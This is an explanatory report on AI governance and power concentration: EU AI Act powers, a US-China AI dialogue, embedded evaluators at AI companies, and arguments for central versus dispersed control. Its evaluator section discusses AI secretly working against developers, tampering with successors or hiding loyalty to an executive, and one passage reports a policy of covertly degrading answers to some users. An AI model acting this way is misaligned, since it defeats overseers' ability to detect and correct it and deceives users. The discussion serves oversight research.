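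The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand information from developers, test their models, order them to withdraw a model from the European market and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A code of practice for the most capable models lists four dangers that developers must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. A company that plotted to seize power might have to hide evidence of the last three. But the Act doesn't cover the robot army, because it exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

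The United States and China agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Such a channel might reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

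In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this promise. Even if both countries kept it, it would not prevent a dictatorship, because a ruler who personally ordered his robots to fire on a crowd would count as the human involved.

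### How much can outside evaluators see?

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model start too late, because a dangerous model might already have begun working inside the company or tampered with its successor. A ruling group inside the company could deliberately use a model in the same ways, so early access matters for both dangers.

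In October, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

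The companies also have some control over what evaluators reveal. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replies in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it removes confidential information but lets evaluators disclose that it has made major cuts.

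Financial ties and fear of dismissal could also compromise the evaluators' work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to warn an evaluator about their boss.

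Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on AI that secretly works against its developers. An evaluator looking for such AI might also detect a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, since both would hide their aims. But an AI that openly obeyed the chief executive would pass the evaluation, because it would be doing what its developer intended. To detect this kind of obedience, evaluators would need to see who gives the AI orders and what they are.

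### One careful leader or many rivals?

Some people think a single well-governed leader would be safer than a race between rivals or wide access to dangerous technology. Bostrom gave the best-known argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary kitchen materials, for example, a few murderous people could destroy many cities.

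Bostrom hypothesized that continued invention will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He considered constant surveillance of everyone as one possible remedy. He did not claim the hypothesis was certainly true, and he warned that a system able to prevent every private act of mass destruction would also make tyranny easier, even if its builders did not intend that.

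Forethought accepts that a single AI project could reduce some dangers, because it could spend more time on safety without close competitors and would have fewer sites to protect from thieves. But nobody outside the project would understand its AI well enough to check for hidden loyalties, and an army that bought all its AI from the project would have no independent system to detect a plot. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. If a government creates one anyway, Forethought wants courts, legislators and preferably allied countries to oversee it.

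Both sides are right under some assumptions. Suppose each holder of a dangerous technology has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it. The yearly risk is about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with 1,000. Now suppose that a sole holder also has a 5% chance a year of using the technology to seize permanent power, but that any four of five holders could stop the fifth. The total yearly risk is then about 5% with one holder and still 0.5% with five. But if competition made the five careless enough to raise each one's chance of causing a catastrophe to about 1%, the total risk with five would also be about 5%.

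How many groups should hold a technology therefore depends on the technology. Forethought would widely share AI that gives strategic advice, give AI that is good at hacking first to people who protect important systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research.

The case for central control is weaker for cheap energy than for AI. Fusion does have one clear military danger, which is that its neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. In 2012, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston found this risk manageable if inspectors had access, since an ordinary fusion plant has no reason to contain uranium. If a group claimed it was keeping its fusion design secret for everyone's safety, others could ask it to share the design under inspection instead.

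Some recent arguments for dispersed AI come from people who take its dangers seriously. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no government, company or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He notes that some threats governments have used to restrict freedom were real. There were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, for example, but he thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. He would accept safeguards but not an attempt to remove every risk.

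Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a few companies already decide who may do advanced AI research. One of his examples is a policy, which Anthropic dropped after criticism, that allowed the company to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI. He proposes a "research commons", in which governments, philanthropists and companies would give independent scientists access to the best models and a lot of computing power. He thinks more independent researchers would also find more safety problems, but he admits that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons might therefore help outsiders understand those companies' AI, but not stop the companies from using it.

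A single leader could promise to share power once the most dangerous period was over. Barak doubts that central control can lead to a decentralised future, and compares the idea to violent revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. The promise would be more believable if other countries could still build their own power plants and AI, because the leader would lose something by breaking it.
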